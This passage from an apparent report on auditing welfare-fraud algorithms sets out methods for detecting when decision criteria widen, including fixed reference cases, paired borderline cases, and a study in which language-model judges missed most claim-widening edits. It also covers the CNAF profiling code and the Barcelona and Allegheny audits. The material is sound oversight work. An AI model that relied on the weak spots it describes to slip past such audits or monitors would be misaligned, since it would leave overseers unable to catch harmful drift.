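The stricter instructions are the better test of whether the method can identify what caused a change in grades. With the lenient judge, the test on new answers was unlikely to attribute the change to the product in any case, because it checks only for falling grades and that judge mostly raised them.

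When both the judge and the product had changed, the method still flagged only the judge. It does this by design because grades from a changed judge are poor evidence about the product, but a real decline in the product stays hidden until someone has dealt with the judge.

The number of fixed answers also mattered. With 50 of them, graded a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which an artificial change had made the judge of the chatbot answers stricter. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new grade on the fixed set, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. A carefully calibrated method related to the cumulative sum gave few false alarms but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

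The benefits office could test its caseworkers the same way, by slipping old claims with settled outcomes into their work. Caseworkers may recognise some of the files, however. Regularly seeing obvious fraud could also change what they regard as suspicious, so the old claims should contain about as much fraud as the new ones.

### Pairs of borderline cases

A large random sample may contain few cases near the edge of a rule, where widening usually starts. An auditor can write borderline cases in pairs that differ in one detail. The verdict should change if that detail is relevant and stay the same if it is irrelevant, such as the order of the documents.

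For example, two tenants file identical claims, and each has an unexplained bank deposit, one from an employer and one from a sister. The council approved a search for undeclared wages, so only the employer's deposit should matter. A version of the system that flags both tenants has gone beyond the mandate. If the office runs such pairs on every version, it can find the first one that did this.

Tests need both kinds of pair because a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass every test that changes an irrelevant detail, and one that reacts to every change would pass every test that changes a relevant detail.

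Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that language models do much better with edits to irrelevant details than with edits that change how much is claimed. They asked seven models whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits changed only the style, format or word order. Others made a claim cover more, such as a larger population, or made it sound more certain. Three people independently judged whether each edit changed how much was claimed, and the researchers kept only the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed.

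The models graded each claim on a scale, and Chen and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the models kept their verdict on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of relevant ones. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the relevant edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%.

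Extending a claim to a larger population changed the models' verdict only 29.9% of the time. This is a concern for using language models to monitor widening, because extending a rule to more people is a similar change. However, the study concerned scientific claims and used mostly small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. An office should test its own judge model on pairs from its own files.

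Journalists found that an irrelevant detail could change whom a benefits system in real use flagged for investigation. France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores more than 13 million households to decide whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains how the newsroom and Le Monde obtained the agency's code and tested invented households on the version from 2014 to 2020. They used 0.6 as an approximate cut-off. Someone with a score of 0.52 would normally escape investigation, but could rise above the cut-off if their last email to the agency was three to four months old. An email from the past two months or from five months ago lowered the score.

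### What defeats these tests

If a supplier has switched off the old model, the office can still compare that model's stored decisions on the reference cases with the current model's. But it can't run the old model on this year's claims, so it can't calculate the 6.1%. This is one reason to keep the archive in working order.

**Inputs the old rule never had.** The current version of the fraud flag uses bank deposits, which the office did not collect in the first year, so nobody can run it properly on that year's claims. The first version still works on this year's claims because it ignores the deposits. The auditor can therefore do only one of the two calculations and can't check whether they agree.

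The reverse happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff stopped using the old questionnaire when the county introduced a new tool to set priorities for housing services. Nobody therefore has the answers needed to score later clients the old way. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) compared the two only on earlier clients, for whom the researchers calculated new scores in retrospect. The correlation between the scores was 0.218, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The new tool changed whom the county regarded as most at risk, but this does not show that the criteria widened.

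People may adapt to the criteria. Tenants who learn that the office checks bank deposits may ask relatives to pay them in cash, and some honest tenants may stop claiming. The decomposition would attribute both to changes in the cases, although the criteria caused them. Tenants who stop claiming don't appear in the data, so the auditor also has to compare the number of claims with an outside estimate of how many people are eligible.

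Tests that rely on reviewers' verdicts can miss widening if the reviewers' own criteria drift. For example, caseworkers may decide which flagged tenants hid wages. If they begin to treat gifts as wages, and the office retrains its model on their verdicts, the model will flag more gifts and the caseworkers will confirm those flags. The model's measured accuracy may even rise. Flip rates avoid this problem because they don't use the verdicts. For tests that do, a second group of reviewers could judge a mixture of old and new files without seeing the dates or the earlier verdicts. The settled answers in a fixed set of test cases can also become outdated, for instance when the law changes what counts as income.

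Missing records can make all of these methods unusable, as an audit of Barcelona's public employment service found. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The shortlisting gap between men and women narrowed from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Nobody can rerun the searches to find out why, because staff did not record the keywords they used, the software did not record whom it left out, and its supplier kept the matching method secret.

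Galdón-Clavell found one exclusion by comparing the candidates with the city's labour force. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force, but none appeared in the pairings. An outside benchmark can reveal such a gap without a replay, but not the stage at which it arose.

A proper replay may now be possible in France. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* published the code of the two oldest versions of the CNAF's formula, and the agency released the code of its current version in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). Le Monde had previously received that version with most of the input names blacked out. If the new release is complete enough to run, anyone could put the same invented households through all three versions and see which households began to count as high-risk, and under which version. The CNAF would have to run the old versions on its own files to find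 out how many real families were affected.
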